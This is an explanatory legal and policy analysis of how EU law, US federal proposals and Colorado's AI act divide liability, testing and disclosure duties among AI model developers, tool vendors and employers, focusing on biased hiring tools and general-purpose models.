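The rules on evidence may matter as much as the rules on who pays. Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to compile documents that do not yet exist. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once the patient shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut both presumptions.

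In *Mobley*, by contrast, Workday kept its bias tests secret because its lawyers had arranged them. The directive protects legal privilege too, but many EU countries do not extend privilege to a company's in-house lawyers, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A vendor in those countries could find it harder to withhold tests that its own legal department ran. The disclosure duty applies only to the parties in the case, so a patient who sues only the vendor would need some other rule to obtain the hospital's logs.

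A directive binds private companies only through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had prepared drafts. Five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

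National laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden proposed easier conditions for presuming a defect, although the directive generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient than its text. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland excludes that defence, which could matter greatly for AI because developers often say they could not have predicted a model's behaviour.

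#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered some of the harms that product liability leaves out, including discrimination. It dealt with fault-based claims and would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk systems from deployers as well as providers. When the Commission presented the proposal in 2022, it used discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which left rejected applicants in Europe to rely on ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

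Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October debate, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That argument is weak on this point, because the Act doesn't establish how providers and deployers should share an award of damages.

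### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on who pays for harm from AI. The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as "Introduced", the first stage, in August 2026 (*AI LEAD Act*).

The bill would apply product liability to AI systems. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous.

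Deployers would face less liability. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. An employer that chose a reckless cut-off in a tool with adjustable cut-offs would probably have done neither. If the developer was also a defendant and could pay, the court would have to dismiss such a deployer from the case on request. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, so the employer might still face a state-law claim.

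If the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, the deployer could take its place and pay what the developer would have owed, with a right to seek the money back. This resembles joint and several liability, but applies only in those two situations. The vendor with $200,000 is hard to fit into this rule, because the bill lets the deployer stand in when the developer "is not a party" to the lawsuit. Under a literal reading, someone owed $700,000 by that vendor might do better to sue only the deployer than to sue both and collect part of the money.

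The provision on shared fault is also confusing. It makes each company "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally means that a company can be made to pay more than its own portion, so a court would have to decide which rule Congress intended.

The bill would bar developers from putting terms in a deployer's contract that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from the system. This goes further than Colorado's ban because it covers liability caps as well as indemnities, though the meaning of "unreasonably" would be disputed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that the bill may be unfair to the companies involved because it would apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law.

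Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give a developer immunity from many claims when professionals such as doctors use its system, provided the developer has published certain documents about it. The professional would bear more of the liability. The immunity would give developers a reason to disclose, but the bill assumes that a doctor who has read the documents can catch the system's mistakes.

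### Disclaimers, caps and insurance

A vendor's contract usually limits what its customers can recover, even before a court divides damages. Business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the product will be accurate, as the contract from Rite Aid's first vendor did. They also commonly cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

Suppose the employer in the joint and several example pays $20,000 a year for the screening tool, and this time the vendor can pay its share of the damages. The employer might pay the applicant the full $1,000,000 and then seek the vendor's $700,000 share. If their contract capped the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the employer would recover only $20,000, less than 3 per cent of that share.

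The cap does not bind the applicant, because she never signed the contract. If each company owes only its share, she can collect $700,000 directly from a solvent vendor. Colorado's rule therefore makes caps less important for the award itself, but they still limit the employer's claims for its own losses, such as the cost of repeating a hiring round.

It's unclear whether section 1707 voids a cap. An employer could argue that a cap holds the vendor harmless for everything above it, but the vendor could point out that the act otherwise leaves commercial contract terms in force. In *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, the law firm Cozen O'Connor advises businesses to check their AI contracts for terms that conflict with the ban.

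Suppliers sometimes take on their customers' legal risks. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over what their AI produced. The promises addressed a fear that was holding back sales. They don't cover discrimination claims against employers, and they don't show that a vendor would offer similar protection against those claims.

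Other companies leave the risk with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported in October that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent. The EU directive would not change that, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money.

Insurance can fill some of these gaps, but the employer has to check which policy applies. US companies usually insure against discrimination claims through employment practices cover rather than general liability. Since January 2026, insurers that use the standard general liability forms from Verisk, an insurance data company, have been able to add an exclusion for generative AI. An employer could therefore be covered for a biased rejection but not for an injury caused by its chatbot. A vendor needs its own policy, and an employer worried about a vendor with $200,000 in the bank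 could require proof of one before buying.

A large bank can negotiate these terms, but an employer with 200 applicants and a $20,000 subscription mostly cannot. A few days of a lawyer's time could cost as much as the tool, and the vendor has little reason to rewrite its standard contract for one small customer. Outsiders rarely see negotiated contracts, so it is hard to know how much better large customers' terms are. Mandatory rules such as Colorado's ban help small deployers most, because they get the protection without having to negotiate for it.

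Customers may pay higher prices if the vendor keeps the liability, though perhaps not much higher. If a vendor with 1,000 customers expected to pay one $700,000 share every five years, it would cost $140 per customer per year. A small employer that took on the same liability through an indemnity would instead face a small chance of ruin. But one flaw in the tool could lead to claims against hundreds of customers at once, and the vendor could then run out of money just when the applicants needed it to pay.

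## General-purpose models whose uses the developer did not choose

A company that sells hiring software can estimate its exposure to discrimination claims because it knows its customers will use the product to choose between applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know how its customers will use it. One customer may use the model to rank résumés, another to translate menus and a third to write code. Rules that depend on intended use, such as Colorado's section 1707, may leave such a developer with little responsibility.

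Much of the experience with hiring tools still applies. An employer that scores applicants with a general-purpose model still sets the cut-off and holds the hiring records, and a small employer still has too few applicants for a reliable test. But general-purpose models differ from hiring tools in several ways that affect who can carry out each duty.

### How general-purpose models change the division

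Nobody can test a model for every job, hospital ward and loan application it might be used for, so the duty to test for a particular use falls more on the vendor or employer that chooses it. The developer can still look for faults that would affect many customers. Gao and colleagues sent pairs of invented candidates to 14 models without working with any employer, and a developer could do the same before each release. Such a test has limits, because Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps once they added a real employer's details to the prompt.

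General-purpose models also add at least one company to the supply chain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. A vendor that built a hiring tool on Copilot would have a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI, and Microsoft itself might not have full information about the model. More of the duty to inform therefore falls on the model's developer, since companies further along the chain can pass on only what they receive. The vendor should test the assembled product, because it is the first company to have all the parts.

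A developer that updates its model frequently has a duty to notify its customers, who then have a duty to test again. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), also by Schnurr, describes a hospital that uses connected AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward.

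If the first vendor recalibrates its system and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, a "high-risk" score will describe a different group of patients. The ward alarms may then become less reliable, even though their vendor changed nothing. The first vendor knows when the change happens, but only the hospital can easily test the systems together.

Duties shift towards the deployer when it customises the model by writing its own instructions, connecting its own data or retraining the model. The developer still chooses the defaults and which settings customers can change, so it should test the range of settings it offers.

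Responsibility is hardest to divide for agents, AI systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose an employer gives an agent access to its email and applicant records and tells it to fill next week's warehouse shifts. The agent might compare applicants, invite some and reject others, even though nobody decided to deploy a hiring tool.

The employer controls which records and accounts the agent can reach, so it should be responsible for that access. The developer controls whether the agent by default stops for approval before such a step, and can test whether it does so reliably. Agents therefore add duties for both. Agents may also use outside services. Schnurr notes that a search engine's operator may not know that an agent has made its service part of a high-risk system, which makes a written agreement hard to arrange.

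### What model developers must tell the firms that build on them

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to "downstream providers", the firms that build AI systems on those models. This requirement has applied since August 2025, unlike the rules on high-risk systems, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching it since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

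Annex XII sets out what the documentation must contain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises it as:

- the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy
- its technical specifications, including its architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output
- instructions, infrastructure and tools for integrating it into a product
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it.

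The developer must supply this documentation without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The vendor in the résumé example could learn from it whether the developer allows hiring uses and what kind of data it trained the model on. The vendor might not learn whether the model scores men and women differently, since the list does not mention results by group. But the documentation must help the vendor understand the model's limitations, so the vendor could argue that it should include any bias the developer has found.

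An employer that only subscribes to a chatbot is not a downstream provider, so Article 53 gives it no right to these documents. The EU also exempts developers of some open-source models from supplying them. To qualify, a developer must release the model without charge under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

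A vendor of a high-risk tool can also get information through the written agreements with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires. Each agreement must enable the vendor to comply fully with the Act, so the vendor could use the agreement to request test results by group. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would help small vendors that cannot negotiate their own.

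Schnurr warns that suppliers may stop selling to makers of high-risk systems if these duties are too uncertain or demanding. That could deprive patients of useful medical tools, for example. The concern is reasonable, but nobody can observe the effect yet because the high-risk rules don't apply yet to uses such as hiring. Several technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the CERRE project behind both of Schnurr's papers.

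### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. In CERRE's view, a company does the last of these when it connects a general chatbot to a batch of résumés and adds a prompt for ranking them, even if it leaves the model unchanged.

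The new provider then has the same duties as a company that rebrands a high-risk system, and the original provider must help it. Under the 2026 amendments, included in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant.

The original provider can avoid all of this by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that bans hiring uses therefore has fewer obligations than one that allows them. An employer that ignores the ban gets no help from the developer, though it may need help more than a specialist vendor would.

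The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. For instance, a system whose terms forbid hiring decisions would still count as high-risk if its advertising showed a recruiter using it to rank candidates.

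This is a sensible test, because a company controls its advertising even when it cannot control its customers. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May 2026 only as a consultation draft. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

#### Changes to a tool that is already high-risk

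CERRE also shows that it can be hard to tell when a customer has substantially modified a tool that was high-risk from the start. In its example, a retailer buys a system that the vendor has had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably substantially modified it and become its provider.

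Smaller changes are less clear-cut. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or change the cut-off through the vendor's own interface. The vendor might also replace the underlying model. Each case depends largely on whether the change was foreseen in the original conformity assessment.

This gives the vendor some control over who must do the later work. The vendor can assess the tool for a wide range of jobs and settings, which costs more but leaves customers free to adjust it. Or it can assess one narrow configuration and leave customers at risk of becoming providers when they change a setting. A vendor that sells a tool with an adjustable cut-off can predict that customers will adjust it, so its assessment should cover the settings it offers.

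Many small updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them counting as substantial. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically reviewing their combined effect, but acknowledges that this would raise companies' compliance costs.

### The compute threshold for modified models

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a new model, with its own duties under Article 53. In its guidelines, the Commission generally presumes this when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

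Take an employer that downloads a model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The employer fine-tunes it, meaning that it trains the model further, on 50,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each. It goes through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

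- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Employer's fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 150 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The employer would have to use about 33,000 times as much computing power to reach the threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the employer cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The fine-tuning falls far below both. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

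The threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects applicants. If the recruiters who handled those 50,000 applications undervalued women, the fine-tuned model may learn to do the same. A modifier that does cross the threshold must document only its own changes and new training data.

This gap is limited because the threshold decides only the employer's duties under the rules for general-purpose models. The employer's system is still high-risk because of what the employer uses it for. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) nevertheless finds it unclear in some cases whether the original developer, the modifier or both must comply. It recommends settling the question by contract, but an employer that downloads a free model will usually have nobody to negotiate with.

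### Colorado's exclusions

Colorado's SB 26-189 defines developers mainly by what companies intended, marketed and knew, and has no compute threshold. The definition contains several exclusions that matter for general-purpose models.

The exclusion for components protects a company that lacks "actual knowledge" that its product is being used in a covered decision tool. Even without the exclusion, a component maker counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for such a tool, or did something similar. A model developer whose engineers helped a vendor build a screening product would have actual knowledge. One that sells API access through its website might not, even if it could easily have guessed the use from the vendor's name.

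The act's actual-knowledge test for components rewards model developers for not asking what their customers are building. The act is stricter about updates, where a developer must give notice of effects that it "reasonably should know" about. Using the same standard for components would have given model developers a reason to ask their larger customers.

An earlier developer is also excluded if an unaffiliated company modifies its system in a way that changes the system's intended or marketed use. This resembles Article 25, but the Colorado General Assembly did not require the earlier developer to help its successor.

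The act's chatbot exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language, if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. ZwillGen, a law firm, expects this exclusion to leave most general-purpose chatbots outside the act.

The second condition seems to require an outright ban. A policy that allowed hiring decisions if a person reviewed them would not meet it, although such a policy might protect applicants better. Developers therefore have a legal reason to choose the stricter wording, whether or not they plan to enforce it.

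### Three cases under both laws

The table shows how the two laws would probably treat three common arrangements. The EU column assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Arrangement | EU AI Act | Colorado | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor builds a screening tool on a licensed model | Vendor is the provider, employer the deployer; model developer must inform the vendor | Vendor is the developer, employer the deployer; model developer may be excluded | In Colorado, the vendor may have no right to information about the model |
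| Employer ranks résumés in a general chatbot, against its usage policy | Employer may become the provider; chatbot's developer need not help | Employer is a deployer on one reading; the act does not apply on another | Nobody may have to test the chatbot for hiring |
| Employer fine-tunes an open-weight model | Employer is both provider and deployer | Employer is only a deployer | Employer may get no documents about the original model |

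#### A vendor's tool built on a licensed model

The EU's division works best here because each company can mostly carry out its duties. The model's developer gives the vendor its documentation, the vendor tests the finished product and writes the instructions, and the employer follows them and monitors the results.

The division of responsibility is less certain if the developer has banned high-risk uses and a vendor builds a high-risk tool anyway. The ban releases the developer from its duty under Article 25(2) to help a new provider, but Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers, contains no such release. CERRE considers it unclear whether the developer would still have to cooperate under Article 25(4). A vendor probably could not expect much help with a use that its contract forbids.

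In Colorado, the vendor has to disclose only the limitations it knows about. Suppose the model's developer has found that the model gives lower ratings to candidates with career gaps. If the developer falls under the component exclusion, the act does not require it to tell the vendor. The vendor can then honestly leave the problem out of its own documents, and the employer never hears of it. The vendor's best protection is to tell the developer in writing what the vendor is building, since that gives the developer actual knowledge.

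#### Résumés pasted into a chatbot

Suppose an employer subscribes to a chatbot whose policy bans its use for hiring decisions. A recruiter pastes in 200 résumés, asks for the best 20 and interviews only those.

DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, so an employer that uses one for a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's duties. This fits the recruiter's conduct, but the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends, so an employer could argue that it misused the chatbot without changing its purpose.

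CERRE treats a similar case as unresolved. In its example, HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise résumés and sometimes to compare candidates systematically. A low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. That would be hard to defend when the assistant only writes an occasional summary, but a recruiter who lets it choose 20 people out of 200 is relying on it for much more. Interviewing those 20 afterwards would not help the employer, because human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

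If the employer does become the provider, it must complete a conformity assessment and prepare technical documentation for a model it cannot inspect. The chatbot's developer doesn't have to help, because it has banned this use. In practice, these requirements would prohibit the use, though not explicitly. That may be a good result if employers know about the requirements, but many will not, and a recruiter with a subscription can start using the chatbot this way in five minutes.

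If the employer does not become the provider, and the chatbot is not high-risk, nobody has to test it for hiring under the high-risk rules. The employer also does not have the deployer's duties under Article 26, such as monitoring the system. Under the draft guidelines, however, if the developer's marketing promoted hiring uses, the chatbot would itself be high-risk and the developer would be its provider.

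The chatbot exclusion in Colorado's law is part of the definition of automated decision-making technology, so it could remove the employer's duties as well as the developer's. If it did, the recruiter would not have to tell applicants that a chatbot had rejected them, and the section on relative fault would not apply. The employer would still be liable under ordinary discrimination law.

The act's wording allows a better reading, in which the act covers an employer that intends to choose applicants with the chatbot, and the employer must send the notices. The exclusion applies only if the chatbot is not intended "by a person" for a consequential decision, and an employer is a person too. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) had proposed nearly the same exclusion without the words "by a person". The developer would still not have to give the employer any documents, because that duty covers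 only uses for which someone marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology.

The second reading makes more sense, since the employer knows how it is using the chatbot. The attorney general could adopt it in the rules. Otherwise, an employer might avoid the act's notice requirements by using a chatbot whose terms forbid hiring decisions instead of a product designed for them.

The type of request also affects whether Colorado's act applies. The act does not treat summarising information for human review as a consequential decision, unless the output includes something like a score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the result. An employer could therefore ask for summaries of applications and read them all without falling under the act. But a summary can omit an applicant's best qualification without the employer or the applicant knowing.

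#### An employer that fine-tunes an open-weight model

An employer that downloads a model and trains it on its own hiring records has more control than either of the others. It chooses the training data, can see the scores and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It could also use Karvonen and Marks's method of adjusting the model's internal calculations, if its staff know how.

The EU gives this employer the duties of both provider and deployer, since a company that builds a system for its own use can be a provider. The employer may have to work without documents from the model's developer, because the open-source rules can exempt the developer from supplying them. Article 25(4) expressly requires a written agreement even for open-source general-purpose models. But a developer that posts a model for anyone to download does not know who has used it in a hiring tool, so it is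 hard to see how such an agreement would be made.

In Colorado, the employer is not a developer, because the act excludes companies that develop a system for internal use and do not supply it to others for consequential decisions. The employer is still a deployer and must notify applicants. Read literally, the act lets a deployer withhold details such as the sources of personal data if no developer gave it those details. An employer that built its own tool already knows them, so it should not benefit from this exception.

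The employer would probably also be the only defendant in a discrimination case. That seems fair if its own training data caused the bias. It is less fair if the original model was biased and its developer knew, but a developer that gives its model away for free is hard to hold responsible. If the employer paid a consultant to turn the model into a hiring tool, the consultant could count as a developer and owe the employer documentation.

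### Usage policies and monitoring

A developer's policy can ban using its model for hiring decisions, or allow it on conditions such as human review and disclosure to applicants. A ban gives the developer more protection under both laws. Conditions may be more useful to a careful employer, because they specify what it should do, and the developer can add advice and test results without contradicting itself.

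Some developers also publish system cards, reports on how they tested a system and what risks they found. A vendor can learn about a general bias from these, but a developer that bans the use of its general-purpose model for hiring has no obvious reason to include hiring tests. A ban can therefore reduce what the developer learns about a use that continues anyway.

Whether a developer can enforce its policy depends on how customers reach the model. The developer cannot monitor a model that customers run on their own computers. If customers rent the model from a cloud company, their requests may go through that company. If they use the developer's own API or chatbot, their requests pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle search them for signs of hiring decisions.

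CERRE says monitoring all uses may be difficult or impossible for a developer with many API customers. Even a developer with few customers may see little of how they use the results. A request to compare two résumés could come from a recruiter, a careers adviser, a researcher testing for bias or an applicant comparing herself with a friend.

False alarms would be a problem even with a good detector. Suppose one request in 1,000 breaks the ban on hiring decisions, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 breaches and 9,990 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. Looking for patterns across an account, such as hundreds of résumés with the same instruction, would work better than judging single requests.

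A hospital or law firm may use a model only if the developer agrees by contract not to keep or read its requests. Such agreements protect patients and clients. Résumés sent to a model also contain personal information that applicants did not choose to share with an AI company. Automated checks that keep no text are less intrusive than having staff read requests, but the developer cannot investigate a flagged request without reading it.

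### Whether a ban should shift responsibility

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties among model developers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Foreseeability and benefit both count against letting a developer rely only on a policy that bans a use such as hiring. Hiring is a foreseeable use of a system that can read and compare documents, and the developer collects the same subscription whether or not the customer obeys the policy. An unenforced ban takes almost no effort to write, so it is weak evidence that the developer tried to prevent the banned use.

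Developers have a stronger reply on control. The employer knows that it is making a hiring decision and can read the policy, while the developer has to infer both from fragments of text. If developers were liable for every breach they could have detected, they would have to inspect far more of their customers' work or block any request that mentioned a résumé. Blocking those requests would also stop applicants from getting help and researchers from testing for bias. Some developers might promise all their customers complete confidentiality to avoid being able to detect breaches.

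That last response shows the weakness of any rule based on what a developer knows or has chosen to be able to see. Colorado's law already has this weakness. A developer that discovers a forbidden hiring use could do nothing and still comply with the documentation section, because its duty to supply documents covers only uses consistent with what it intended and contracted for.

A better test would be whether the developer took reasonable steps to make its ban effective. The easiest step is to keep its marketing consistent with the ban, as the Commission's draft recognises. The system could also warn anyone who asks it to rank job applicants, which would not require staff to read anything. CERRE has asked regulators to clarify whether developers need to back up such restrictions with technical safeguards, and what level would be enough.

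A developer that took these steps would have a good case for leaving the employer to test a forbidden use. Its case would be much weaker if its sales staff knew that a large customer was breaking the ban and renewed the contract anyway, since learning that requires no surveillance. Either way, the ban does not justify keeping quiet about a bias the developer has already found. Publishing the finding would take little effort and would also reach employers whose use the developer cannot see.
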